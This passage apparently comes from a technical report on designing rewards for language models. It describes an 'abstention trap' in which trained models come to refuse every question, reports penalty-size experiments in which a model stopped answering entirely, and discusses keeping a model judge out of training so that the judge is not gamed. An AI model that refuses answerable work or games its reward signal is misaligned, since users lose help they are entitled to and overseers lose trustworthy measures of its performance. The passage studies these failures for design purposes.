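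Rewards for declining can cause trouble even when the checker is exact. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in models trained with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the refusals get the highest reward. Once every answer in a group is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

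*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how much the size of the penalty matters. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on school mathematics problems and was initially right on 70% of those it answered. In one run, the penalty made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy. The model passed that level within 40 steps and kept answering 94% of problems. In two runs with a larger penalty, which required 90% accuracy, the model reached only 77% to 80% and stopped answering by step 80. A model may be more likely to stop answering on judged fields, since its accuracy on them probably improves more slowly than on school mathematics.

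One alternative is to have the model always answer and state its confidence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) discusses a reward that combines correctness with a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). An operator can then set or change the confidence threshold after training, without retraining the model.

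On balance, judged fields should earn a reward only on documents with human labels. On other documents, the developer can leave these fields out of the reward, so that the policy's answers neither raise nor lower it. The developer can then keep the model judge out of training, so that its verdicts on new documents remain a more independent measure of how well the policy infers values.
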